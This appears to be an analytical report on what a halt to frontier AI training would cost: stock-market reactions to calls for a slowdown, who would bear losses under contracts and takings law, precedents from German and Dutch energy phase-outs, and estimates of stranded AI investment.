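At the end of 2025, Alphabet was worth about $3.8 trillion, Microsoft $3.6 trillion, Amazon $2.5 trillion and Meta $1.7 trillion. Together with Nvidia, they made up about a quarter of the S&P 500. Microsoft has since overtaken Nvidia at least once, in mid-November (Ehsan 2026: *Nvidia Is Back Below $4 Trillion, and Microsoft Just Passed It*). If the total value of the companies in the index has moved in line with the index, Nvidia's share has fallen from about 8% in September to a little over 5% now.

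OpenAI's shares are not publicly traded, so they have no market price. The company recently lowered the valuation it was seeking from new investors to $1.25 trillion and cut the amount it hoped to raise from $30 billion to $20 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower*). Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, so investors would be paying 25 times revenue. Nearly all of that valuation depends on growth. Without growth, OpenAI would need a yearly profit of $125 billion, two and a half times its present revenue, to justify the price at a 10% discount rate.

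Anthropic's shares began trading in November. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. At OpenAI's multiple of 25 times annual revenue, Anthropic would be worth $1.7 trillion. This is only a rough comparison, because Anthropic has been growing faster than OpenAI and its actual share price changes daily.

A training halt would not necessarily stop either lab's revenue from growing, and it would save them most of their research costs. But OpenAI's results in the autumn suggest that growth can fade quickly when a new model disappoints. Xinhua reported that the company's annualized revenue had barely changed in two months and was nearly 20% below its target, after a muted response to GPT-6.2. Some of the customers OpenAI had expected may have gone to Anthropic.

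### September 14, 2026

The closest thing to a market test of a halt came on Monday, September 14. Two days earlier, Amodei had called for slower AI development in his essay, and Altman and Musk had quickly agreed. The table shows how share prices had moved by Monday's close.

| Company or index | Change on September 14 |
|---|---|
| Corning (optical fiber) | −13.69% |
| SoftBank (investor in OpenAI) | −10.7% |
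| ASML (machines for making chips) | −7.25% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −5.9% |
| Micron (memory) | −5.25% |
| Broadcom | −4.77% |
| Nvidia | −3.36% |
| SpaceX | −2% |
| Amazon | −1.25% |
| S&P 500 | −0.48% |
| Microsoft | +2.03% |
| Meta | +2.73% |
| Alphabet | +3.08% |

The figures for Nvidia, Broadcom, Micron and ASML, including Nvidia's $176.6 billion loss in market value, come from 郑 (2026), *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元*. Those for Corning and the four hyperscalers come from Yicai's closing report. The semiconductor index figure comes from a headline in 每日经济新闻's *美股“科技七巨头”盘初普跌，苹果跌0.52%，谷歌跌0.41%* (2026). The moves for SoftBank, SpaceX and the S&P 500 come from Choe (2026), *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*.

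Companies that sell equipment for new data centers and chip factories fell the most, while three of the four largest buyers rose. Makers of electrical equipment, such as Siemens Energy and Schneider Electric, also fell, according to 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026). This pattern is roughly what one would expect if investors thought construction would slow, because equipment orders fall by a much larger percentage than demand for computing does.

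In *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026), Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, says that if progress slowed, Microsoft, Amazon and Google would stop building data centers "and just digest what they have." Their revenue could keep rising while their capital expenditure fell. Amazon's cash flow surged in the same way after the pandemic, when it stopped adding warehouses but kept using the ones it had.

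The hyperscalers' gains that day fit Luria's account. They grew between the morning and the close, with Alphabet's rising from almost 2% to over 3%. Amazon fits less well, since it builds more than any of the others and its shares fell. Luria also understates how hard it would be to stop, because purchase commitments would limit how quickly a company like Alphabet could cut its spending.

Another analyst, Dan Ives, expected spending to continue. He argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta, software companies and other model developers would use the time to catch up, and that China was not slowing. The Chinese lab Z.ai had raised another $5 billion that weekend. Ives's argument could explain why Meta rose, but it applies only to a voluntary slowdown, because a binding halt would cover Meta too.

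Choe reports that shares in software companies rose after earlier falls caused by fear of competition from AI, with Autodesk up 7.8%, Intuit 5.5% and Adobe 5.3%. Microsoft also sells a lot of software, so part of its gain may have come from the easing of that fear.

Many people doubted that any slowdown was coming. Luria pointed out that no lab had announced a moratorium on training and said "until they say that, they're not actually slowing down." President Trump played down the need for government checks on AI development because he worried about losing America's lead over China. According to 郑, Emmanuel Cau of Barclays said the basic question was whether capital expenditure would fall or grow more slowly for the sake of safety. A modest cut in spending by worried companies would hurt Nvidia, but it would be much milder than a halt.

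### Other news that day

Investors had other bad news. Brent crude neared $110 a barrel in the morning as fighting in the Middle East reduced supplies. The yield on ten-year US government bonds reached 5% for the first time in nearly three years, and traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that Wednesday, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Higher interest rates reduce the present value of distant profits, so they hurt fast-growing companies most.

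These worries probably explain little of the fall in chip shares. The ten-year yield closed at 4.98%, only 0.02 percentage points above Friday's close. Raising the discount rate by that much would lower the value of the growing chipmaker in the first table by about 0.2%. Oil and interest rates also affect most companies, yet more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell. Even if Nvidia normally moved twice as much as the market, the index's 0.48% fall would account for only about one percentage point of Nvidia's 3.36% fall.

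SoftBank's fall is harder to interpret because Altman had also told Fortune that OpenAI would probably not go public until 2027, which delayed when SoftBank could cash out its stake.

The effect could also have begun before Monday. 郑's figures imply that Nvidia had already lost about 5% in the four trading days before the essay appeared. Investors had long worried that AI shares were too expensive, but the safety debate had also become heated that week, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. If the debate caused some of the selling, Monday's fall understates the market's reaction.

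The fall did not last. The Fed raised rates on Wednesday and the Dow Jones index dropped 631 points (Dittman, 2026, *Dow Falls 631 Points After Fed Hikes Rates*). Technology shares surged the next day, which *Stocks Soar as Fed Uncertainty Fades* (Venema, 2026) linked to easing bond yields. By Friday the technology-heavy Nasdaq was up 0.72% for the week, according to the Chinese technology site TMTPost, and the S&P 500 was almost unchanged. The Nasdaq set a record the following Monday, with chip shares rising on optimism about a new AI agent from Meta (Venema, 2026, *Nasdaq Jumps 599 Points to Hit a New High*).

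By October 6 Nvidia had risen about 18% from its September 14 close, to another record. Bloomberg's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026) credited a strong revenue forecast and the largest share buyback in history. The recovery could mean that investors had stopped worrying about a slowdown, or that the good news outweighed their worry. Bloomberg also described Nvidia's valuation as near its lowest in several years, presumably relative to its profits. Investors already doubted that Nvidia's growth would last, so a halt would have removed less of its value than if they had expected rapid growth for another decade.

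### Probability times loss

If investors had previously given a halt almost no chance, the fall in a share price should equal:

*Rise in the probability of a halt × share of the company's value lost if the halt happens*

One price change cannot determine both numbers. Nvidia's 3.36% fall fits every row of this table.

| Loss in Nvidia's value if a halt happens | In trillions of dollars | Rise in probability that fits the fall |
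|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 34 percentage points |
| 25% | 1.3 | 13 points |
| 50% | 2.6 | 6.7 points |
| 77% | 4.0 | 4.4 points |
| 100% | 5.3 | 3.4 points |

Nvidia's share price alone can't show whether investors thought a halt was very unlikely or expected it to do little damage. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a separate estimate of either the probability of a halt or the loss it would cause.

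The starting probability also matters, though less. If investors already saw a 20% chance of a halt that would cut Nvidia's value in half, a rise of about 6.0 percentage points in that probability would be enough to explain the fall.

Comparing companies narrows the possibilities, because the rise in the probability of a halt must be the same for every share. ASML fell 7.25%, and a share cannot lose more than all of its value. If the whole fall came from fear of a halt, the probability must have risen by at least 7.25 points, and Nvidia would lose at most 46% in a halt (3.36 ÷ 7.25). That would rule out a 50% loss for Nvidia paired with a 6.7-point rise in probability, unless investors had already given a halt a sizable chance. Corning's 13.69% fall would lower the limit on Nvidia's loss to 25%.

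These limits are strict only if investors had a single kind of halt in mind, and they could have been considering milder outcomes too. Suppose the essay raised the chance of slower construction by 20 percentage points and the chance of a research halt by 2.7 points. If slower construction would reduce Nvidia's value by 10% and a research halt would reduce it by 50%, its shares should fall by 3.35% (20% × 10% + 2.7% × 50%), almost exactly the actual fall. ASML's fall also fits if the corresponding losses are 26% and 75%. In this example, slower construction accounts for more than half of each company's fall.

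Something like that mixture is more plausible than a sudden fear of a binding ban. Amodei's essay ruled out halting training, Trump opposed new restrictions, and the pattern of winners and losers fits an expectation of lower spending. The September 14 price moves therefore help show which companies investors think would suffer if AI construction slowed, but they are a poor guide to how much those companies would lose in a research halt.

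### Bigger moves for other reasons

Other news has moved Nvidia's shares much further.

| Date | News | Change in Nvidia's market value |
|---|---|---|
| January 27, 2025 | DeepSeek's low-cost models | −17% (almost $600 billion) |
| August 27, 2026 | Nvidia's forecast of about 70% revenue growth | +8.74% ($442 billion) |
| September 14, 2026 | Calls for slower AI development | −3.36% ($177 billion) |
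| November 23, 2026 | Return of Nvidia's chief executive | more than +$950 billion |
| December 4, 2026 | Delayed accounts and weak OpenAI revenue | −7.81% (about $280 billion) |

Nvidia's August forecast of revenue growth for the fiscal year ending in early 2028 added two and a half times as much to its market value as the calls for a slowdown removed in September. This shows how closely its share price follows the sales expected one or two years ahead. A binding halt would force Nvidia to withdraw such forecasts, so its shares would probably fall many times further than they did in September.

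The DeepSeek episode is the closest parallel to a research halt, because it made investors fear that labs would need far fewer chips to train good models. The Chinese lab had put the cost of DeepSeek-V3's final training run at under $6 million, and in January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. The large technology companies nevertheless kept raising their capital expenditure, and in July Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion. Investors had misjudged how buyers would respond to cheaper training, and they could misjudge a halt too. But demand held up in 2025 partly because labs could use spare chips to train larger models, which the law would prevent under a halt.

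The swings of late 2026 had little to do with AI safety. Nvidia's market value dropped below $4 trillion in November on a report of turmoil on its board, Ehsan wrote. Sputnik's *Nvidia Market Cap Adds Almost $1Trln After Huang's Return* (2026) reported that Nvidia gained more than $950 billion on the day it reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. The gain exceeded $1.1 trillion at one point during trading, the largest in stock-market history, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia adds $1.1 trillion in a single session, a stock market first* (2026). Even Alphabet, a steadier company, lost nearly 940 billion yuan (roughly $135 billion) in market value on September 23, according to 21世纪经济报道's *谷歌市值一夜跌近9400亿元，美股存储芯片下挫，金银油集体拉升* (2026). Given moves of this size, a 3.36% fall is hard to interpret precisely.

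Share prices on December 4 offer better evidence about the companies that rent computing to labs. Nvidia's fall had several causes, including a delayed quarterly filing and a hostile Senate hearing the day before, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). But the report that OpenAI was falling behind its revenue target bore directly on its suppliers. CoreWeave fell 12%, two other neoclouds, Nebius and Iren, each fell 11%, and Oracle dropped to its lowest price in more than three years. A research halt would affect these companies' shares in the same way, by making investors doubt that labs can grow fast enough to pay for what they have ordered. Anthropic's shares rose 4% that day, perhaps because investors expected it to gain from OpenAI's troubles. They would have less reason to expect such a gain in a halt, because both labs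 would have to stop training at once.

### Market value and stranded value

These losses in market value do not measure stranded investment. Nvidia owns few factories and little of the computing equipment it has sold. Most of its market value comes from expected profits on chips that have not been made yet. If a halt prevented those sales, Nvidia's shareholders would be poorer, but the buyers would keep the money they had planned to spend.

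The chipmaker in the first table would lose 59% of its value if its growth ended for good. The same percentage fall from Nvidia's December value would cost its shareholders about $2 trillion, four times the roughly $500 billion that the four largest builders are spending on AI in 2026. In a construction halt, the chips already in those builders' data centers could gain value even as Nvidia's shares collapsed.

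## Who would bear the loss under contracts and law?

If a government banned frontier training but left inference lawful, labs would bear most of the loss for as long as they could pay, because they have promised to pay for computing whether or not they use it. Once a lab ran out of money, its suppliers and their lenders would bear the remaining loss. American courts would probably not order the government to compensate any of them, though Congress could choose to compensate them.

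### The clauses that matter

| Clause | What it does | If the law bans training but allows inference |
|---|---|---|
| Take-or-pay | Makes the customer pay an agreed minimum even if it uses less | The lab keeps paying |
| Force majeure | Excuses a party when an event beyond its control stops it from performing | Little help to the lab, which can still pay and still receive the computing |
| Change in law | Sets who bears the cost of new legislation, through a new price or a right to leave | Depends on the wording |
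| Termination | Lists the grounds for ending the contract early | Depends on the wording; some contracts allow it only after a serious breach |

Force majeure clauses often mention acts of government, but many exclude the duty to pay money, and New York courts read them narrowly. A customer with no helpful clause could still argue that the new law had destroyed the whole purpose of the contract.

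A government restriction on a tenant's business does not always excuse the tenant from paying rent. In August 1941 a car dealer leased a lot in Beverly Hills for five years to sell new cars. A few months later the federal government restricted sales of new cars because of the war, and the dealer left and stopped paying. In *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944), the California Supreme Court ruled that he still owed the rent, because his landlord had offered to let him use the lot for other business and because anyone leasing a car lot in 1941 could have foreseen wartime restrictions. A lab that could still serve customers from its training cluster would face the same two objections.

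Who bears the loss depends partly on whether the law stops the supplier from fulfilling its contract. Under a construction halt, a cloud company might be unable to install the chips it had promised. Force majeure would normally excuse the company, and the lab would not have to pay for computing it never received. A construction halt would therefore shift more of the loss to companies with unfinished sites than a research halt, which would leave most of it with labs.

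### One idle gigawatt

Suppose a cloud company runs a one-gigawatt site for a lab that has promised it $10 billion a year for five years. Each year the cloud company pays $7.1 billion to the lender that financed the chips, $1.5 billion in rent to the building's owner, $0.6 billion for power and $0.3 billion for staff and upkeep. It keeps the remaining $0.5 billion. The building's owner uses $1.1 billion of the rent to repay its own lender. These terms are invented, but they roughly fit Epoch AI's estimates of what such a site costs to build and run.

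The table shows who loses what if a halt leaves the site idle for a year.

| Loss in one year, billions of dollars | Lab has to pay, and can | Lab may cancel | Lab and cloud company both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloud company | saves 0.3 | 9.7 | 0.5 |
| Chip lender | 0 | 0 | 7.1 |
| Building's owner | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Building's lender | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Power supplier | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
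| Chipmaker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9.7 | 9.7 | 9.7 |

The last column leaves out what the lab's shareholders lose when the lab fails. It also overstates the power supplier's loss if the supplier can sell the electricity to someone else.

Finding a new tenant would help far more than any contract clause. If a company serving existing models took the site at a 29% lower price, it would pay $7.1 billion a year, and the total loss would fall to $2.9 billion in every column. In the last column, the new tenant's money would probably go first to power, upkeep and rent, because the site cannot run without them. The chip lender would then receive $4.7 billion instead of $7.1 billion.

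The chipmaker loses nothing in the table because it has already sold the chips. It would lose money if it had also lent to the lab or guaranteed its debts. Broadcom has done both for Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom covers Anthropic's chip rent under $42 billion of notes. Anthropic adds the 9% interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash. At that rate, each $1 billion of rent would grow into a debt of about $1.5 billion after five years.

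### What Anthropic has signed

Anthropic could still owe payments under its largest cloud contracts after a ban on training. It can end its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach, according to Zinner (2026), *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. A ban would not be a breach by the supplier. However, the minimum payments to Google and Amazon have exceptions, which could save Anthropic a great deal in a halt if any of them covers new legislation.

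Other commitments are easier to escape. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, found that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in commitments Anthropic reported in early November carries a right to terminate or depends on conditions the supplier has yet to meet, such as financing, buildings or regulatory approval. For example, $34.9 billion of a contract with the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility. A halt would make lenders more cautious, so some suppliers might never raise the money. Anthropic would then owe them nothing for that capacity, and the suppliers would have to absorb whatever they had already spent.

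A supplier can bear the loss even while the lab is solvent, as SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic show. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the contracts' initial periods end in January and March 2027. At the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay about $9.3 billion during the notice period and nothing afterward, although the contracts could be worth up to $120.5 billion. One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic, accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue.

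Anthropic's 20-year power contracts are harder to leave. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a data-center host's power contract. Anthropic has publicly promised to cover any rise in consumers' electricity prices that its data centers cause, including the cost of grid upgrades. Households could point to that promise if a halt left them paying for unused power lines, but a public pledge is much harder to enforce than a contract.

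Anthropic could pay its suppliers for a while. By Mowshowitz's count, it had about $131 billion on hand in October, enough to cover roughly a year and a half of its scheduled payments even with no revenue. It can also ask Google for up to $20 billion more, but Zinner notes that Google may defer part of this funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Slower growth in a halt could therefore delay some of this funding when Anthropic most needed it.

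If Anthropic missed payments, several companies in the chain might be hit at once. Anthropic's filing warns that failing to meet certain obligations could trigger defaults on others, force it to repay debt sooner and endanger its access to computing, as Mills reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026).

Anthropic's customer contracts cover only a small part of what it has committed to spend. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn. In June, customers were contractually bound to buy about $10.8 billion of future services, while Anthropic's own fixed or minimum purchase commitments were nearly 25 times as large. The company is now offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year deals they cannot cancel, which would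 pass some of the risk on to them.

Anthropic's IPO filing warns investors about regulation in general terms. One passage, quoted in Ortutay (2026), *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, says that a serious safety incident at any frontier lab could bring "sweeping regulatory responses". Another, quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, mentions "disproportionate regulatory action" against the company over its views on safety. Neither passage mentions a limit on training, but a shareholder would struggle to argue that "sweeping" responses could not include one.

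### Takings law in the United States

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) applies this to an outright seizure. If the government took all 100 million shares of a company trading at $2 a share, it would pay $200 million, although shareholders might sue for more. Under a halt, owners would keep their chips and lose only one way of using them. Courts treat such a restriction as a taking only if it goes too far, and the Supreme Court has two main tests for deciding when it does.

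The stricter rule for governments comes from *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). David Lucas had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots before the state banned building on them. The Court ruled that a regulation is a taking if it removes all economically beneficial use of land, unless older principles of property or nuisance law already prohibited that use. A cluster that can still serve customers has substantial beneficial use left. The Court also said that owners of movable goods, unlike landowners, should expect that new regulation might make their property worthless. Chip owners would therefore find it hard to use *Lucas* even under a much harsher halt.

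Most other claims fall under *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The city had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower of more than 50 stories on top of it. The Court considered the owner's economic loss, its reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. It found no taking, partly because the owner could keep running the station at a profit.

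A narrow halt would cause too small a loss to pass this test. By the earlier estimate, new chips would lose about 5% of their value, and only about 39% even under a research halt. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Court allowed Los Angeles to ban brickmaking in one district without compensation, although the owner said the ban cut his land's value from $800,000 to $60,000. A chip owner might argue that the network between racks was a separate piece of property that had lost nearly all its value. But in *Penn Central* the Court considered the whole property, and the network is only a small part of a cluster's hardware cost.

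The owners have a better argument about expectations, because training was legal when they bought the chips and the federal government had encouraged them to build. The character of the action would probably favor the government if the halt was a safety rule that applied to every lab. A law written to hurt one company would be easier to challenge.

Two other cases suggest that the government could stop an industry for years without compensating owners. In 1942 the federal government ordered nonessential gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could go to wartime work. The Supreme Court denied the mine owners compensation in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Court ruled that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A temporary training halt would partly resemble each case.

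Companies further along the chain would have even weaker claims. In 1918 the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output, and a customer, Omnia, lost a valuable contract to buy some of it. The Supreme Court held in 1923 that the government had frustrated Omnia's contract without taking it, and so owed Omnia nothing. A landlord whose tenant went bankrupt after a halt would face the same reasoning.

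The government would be more likely to owe compensation if it took physical control of chips or data centers. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court required compensation when a federal program made farmers hand over part of their raisin crop. A law that made owners surrender chips would look similar. It is less clear whether the government would owe compensation for placing permanent inspectors inside data centers, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The Court has treated a rule giving union organizers access to farms as a taking, but it made an exception for many health and safety inspections.

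### Foreign investors

Some foreign investors could sue the host government under an investment treaty, before an arbitration tribunal instead of in the country's own courts. These treaties usually forbid expropriation without compensation, including indirect expropriation by regulation. They also require "fair and equitable treatment", which many tribunals interpret as protecting an investor's legitimate expectations.

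Whether a foreign investor can sue the US government under a treaty depends on where the investor is based. The United States has no treaty allowing such claims with Japan, where SoftBank is based. Its trade agreement with Singapore does allow them, and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC has invested in Anthropic. American companies with data centers abroad could use similar treaties to sue other governments.

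A case about a fuel additive shows how hard it would be for investors to win compensation for a halt. California banned the additive, MTBE, because it was contaminating drinking water. Methanex, a Canadian company that made one of its ingredients, claimed about $970 million from the United States under the North American Free Trade Agreement. In 2005 the tribunal dismissed the claim and ordered Methanex to pay the government's legal costs. It reasoned that a nondiscriminatory regulation with a public purpose is not an expropriation unless the government had specifically promised the investor that it would not regulate. A signed agreement that training at a data center would stay legal might count as such a promise, but a tax break would not.

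### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Germany eventually paid for a ban on nuclear power that its highest court had mostly upheld. A 2002 law capped how much more electricity each nuclear plant could produce before closing. In late 2010 Angela Merkel's government raised these caps, extending the plants' lives by an average of 12 years. The Fukushima accident in Japan happened three months later. By August 2011 parliament had canceled the increase, closed eight reactors and set final dates for the other nine, the last of them in 2022.

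In December 2016, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a challenge by E.ON, RWE and the Swedish state-owned company Vattenfall. It held that the phase-out was not an expropriation, because the state had not acquired the plants, and it refused compensation for the extra quotas of 2010. But it found that the companies were entitled to some compensation for two narrower losses. The first was the part of their original 2002 quotas that RWE and Vattenfall could not use before the closing dates. The second was money that some owners had spent on their plants between October 28, 2010, when parliament approved the extension, and March 16, 2011, when the government began to reverse it.

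Parliament passed a compensation law in 2018, but the court found in 2020 that it was inadequate and had never taken effect. Vattenfall had been pursuing a separate claim since 2012 under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investments in energy. The company sought about €4.7 billion before interest. In March 2021 the government settled every case at once, so the arbitrators never ruled on whether Germany had broken the treaty.

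| Company | Settlement, millions of euros | Main reason for payment |
|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 1,425 | Unused electricity quotas |
| RWE | 880 | Unused electricity quotas |
| EnBW | 80 | Investments made after the 2010 extension |
| E.ON | 42.5 | Investments made after the 2010 extension |
| Total | about 2,428 | |

Over 90% of the money therefore went to companies that had lost production volumes the state had expressly granted them. AI companies have no comparable right to a set amount of training. A training cluster can also be used to serve customers, whereas a nuclear plant has no other use. On the German court's reasoning, AI companies would have a good claim mainly where a government had formally encouraged a specific investment and then quickly changed its policy. The settlement also shows that a government may have to pay compensation a decade after the ban.

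Germany was more generous to coal companies. When it decided in 2020 to stop burning coal by 2038, it promised its two main lignite producers, RWE and LEAG, up to €4.35 billion in compensation.

### The Dutch coal ban

The Netherlands refused to pay for a similar policy. In 2019 it banned the use of coal to generate electricity from 2030, when RWE's and Uniper's newest coal plants there would be only about 15 years old. Both companies sued. In November 2022 the district court in The Hague accepted that the ban interfered with their property but ruled that the state owed them nothing. The judges found that the companies could have foreseen measures to cut carbon emissions when they invested, and that they had ten years to earn money from coal or convert the plants to another fuel.

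RWE and Uniper also began arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty, with RWE claiming €1.4 billion. Uniper agreed to drop its case as a condition of a German government bailout. RWE withdrew after Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that EU law did not allow such arbitration between an EU company and an EU state.

An older coal plant in Amsterdam had to close with much less notice, at the end of 2019, and the Dutch government paid its owner, Vattenfall, €52.5 million. This suggests that owners of AI assets would have a stronger claim to compensation if a halt were sudden than if it came with a long transition. But ten years' notice would be worth far more to an AI company than it was to RWE, because a chip bought today loses nearly all its value in that time. Even two years' notice would let an owner use up about half the value of its new chips.

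### Compensating investors who had warning

Investors in AI had plenty of warning by late 2026. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) in June that anyone betting on these companies should have expected the government to intervene. The heads of the leading labs discussed a slowdown in September. People who bought Anthropic's shares in November could read on the first page of its filing that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. The filing also raises the possibility of nationalization, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

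The main economic argument against compensation is that it encourages bad investments. Suppose a data center useful mainly for training costs $10 billion. It would be worth $11 billion if training continued and $5 billion under a halt, which has a 25% chance. Its expected value is $9.5 billion, so a careful investor would not build it. If the government promised to make up the $6 billion difference, the investor would build it, and taxpayers would bear the risk. The investor would also have no reason to pay extra for a site that other customers could use. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow made a general version of this argument in 1986, comparing changes in the law with other business risks that investors have to judge for themselves.

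Full compensation could also give a windfall to investors who bought shares at a price already lowered by the chance of a halt. A government that expected a large compensation bill might delay a halt it thought necessary for safety.

Supporters of compensation can reply that public debate does not give investors the same warning as a law. In September 2026, neither the American president nor Amodei was proposing a ban on training. If discussion alone were enough warning, governments could avoid paying for almost any controversial measure by discussing it first. The Supreme Court rejected a similar idea in *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), holding that buying land after a restriction takes effect does not automatically bar the new owner from challenging it.

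One could also argue that if a halt makes everyone safer, it is unfair for a few companies and their lenders to pay for all of it. This argument is weaker where the companies' own products created the danger, and weaker still where shareholders had been earning high returns for taking the risk. It is stronger for a pension fund that lent money for a building or a power line and never stood to share in a lab's profits.

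In practice, governments may pay mainly to reduce opposition. Companies with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake could fight a halt in court for years, as German utilities did over the nuclear phase-out, and a government might settle to avoid the delay. It might therefore offer compensation only to owners who agree to inspections or drop their lawsuits.

A cutoff date would partly solve the incentive problem. The German court protected spending only up to the day the government began to reverse its policy. A legislature could likewise compensate AI investments made before it formally proposed a halt and exclude later ones. Contracts make this harder to apply, because a lab may have signed for a 2029 data center before the cutoff while the builder has not yet started construction. Paying for the whole contract would cover money the companies could still avoid spending.

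## How much would different kinds of halt strand, and what would reduce the loss?

By a rough estimate, a research halt that began in January 2027 and had no end date would strand about $460 billion of AI investment. A construction halt would strand about $650 billion and a narrow halt about $60 billion. All three figures rest on assumptions that could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

### Published estimates

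There seems to be no published estimate of what investors would lose in a training halt. The closest is an October forecast of losses without a halt, from the research and advisory firm Gartner (2026). It warned that owners might have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure by the end of 2030 if spending continued at its current pace. As *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) explains, the forecast assumes that data-center owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their investment, financing costs and a 12% return, but would get at most $3.6 trillion.

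Most of the investment in that forecast has not been made yet. Gartner expects companies to spend $7.5 trillion from 2025 through 2030, but only about $1.5 trillion of that before 2027. At least $2 trillion of the possible write-downs therefore concern equipment that nobody will have bought by then. If Gartner is right, a halt that stopped construction would prevent some losses as well as cause others.

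MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, make a similar argument about local opposition. If the industry can support 100 new data centers but plans 1,000, voters who block the other 900 save it from a glut. This argument holds only if demand is weak, which is disputed. Azhar (2026), in *Madness and mayhem*, puts AI revenue at $345 billion a year, 4.2 times its level a year earlier.

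### An open estimate

The estimate applies one formula to four groups of assets:

*Stranded value = value when the halt begins × share of that value lost*

The values start from the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which was about $250 billion in 2024 and will be about $730 billion in 2026. 艾小智 (2026), in *硅谷AI大厂踩刹车，英伟达和白宫先慌了*, reports that the four companies' 2026 plans were up 77% on the year, which implies about $410 billion for 2025. About 70% of the money goes to AI, and about 65% of that buys servers and networking. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, finds nearly the same split at a typical AI campus, with two-thirds of the cost in computing equipment and one-third in buildings and power. Goldman Sachs puts AI capital expenditure at $765 billion in 2026, about 1.5 times the four companies' AI spending, so multiplying each sum by 1.5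 includes the other builders.

If chips lose 30% of their value each year, those installed by January 2027 will be worth about $650 billion then. If a site takes two years to build and the owner spends evenly over that time, unfinished sites will represent about one year's spending on buildings, or $270 billion. Finished buildings, with their cooling and power equipment, account for another $240 billion. These figures leave out chip factories, power plants and transmission lines because there are no good figures for AI's share of them.

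The last group, commitments, includes only chips that are too far along in production to cancel. If the four companies spend a trillion dollars in 2027 and half of that year's chips are already in production when the halt begins, those in production would be worth $340 billion. Companies have signed contracts for far more. Software Strategies Blog cites a Citi estimate of $1.7 trillion for the hyperscalers' combined backlog in mid-2026, but much of that is for services from equipment that nobody has started to make.

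| Loss from a halt with no end date, billions of dollars | Value in January 2027 | Narrow halt | Research halt | Construction halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed chips | 650 | 33 | 254 | 78 |
| Projects under construction | 270 | 7 | 48 | 243 |
| Long-lived assets in use | 240 | 2 | 24 | 24 |
| Commitments (chips in production) | 340 | 17 | 133 | 306 |
| **Total** | **1,500** | **59** | **459** | **651** |
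| Total, low case | | 28 | 219 | 328 |
| Total, high case | | 125 | 815 | 851 |

Installed chips lose 5%, 39% and 12% of their value in the three halts, as estimated earlier. Chips still in production also lose 5% and 39% in the first two, but they lose 90% in a construction halt because their owners can install them only as occasional replacements. Unfinished sites also lose 90% in a construction halt, because little more than the land and the grid connection keeps its value.

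In the first year, companies would order about 6% fewer chips under a narrow halt and 44% fewer under a research halt. The estimate assumes that the same share of unfinished sites would go five years without a tenant, costing the owner about 40% of a site's value. Finished buildings would stay mostly full, and their losses of 1%, 10% and 10% are guesses.

For the narrow and research halts, the result depends most on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. The central case assumes an elasticity of one. Changing only that assumption gives a research-halt total of $280 billion at an elasticity of two and $730 billion at one-half. The full low and high cases also change how long sites stay empty and how much value finished buildings lose.

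MacCarthy and Klaus note that Anthropic's most expensive model, Fable 5, had leveled off at about 11% of revenue from the company's tools, which suggests that customers can do a lot with cheaper models. But they report that companies are becoming more careful about their AI bills.

For a construction halt, the range of estimated losses comes mainly from the installed chips. They lose $254 billion if their earnings keep falling by 30% a year after the initial drop, and gain $221 billion if the shortage of new chips keeps their earnings steady. That gain would lower the total loss but would not help the owner of an unfinished site.

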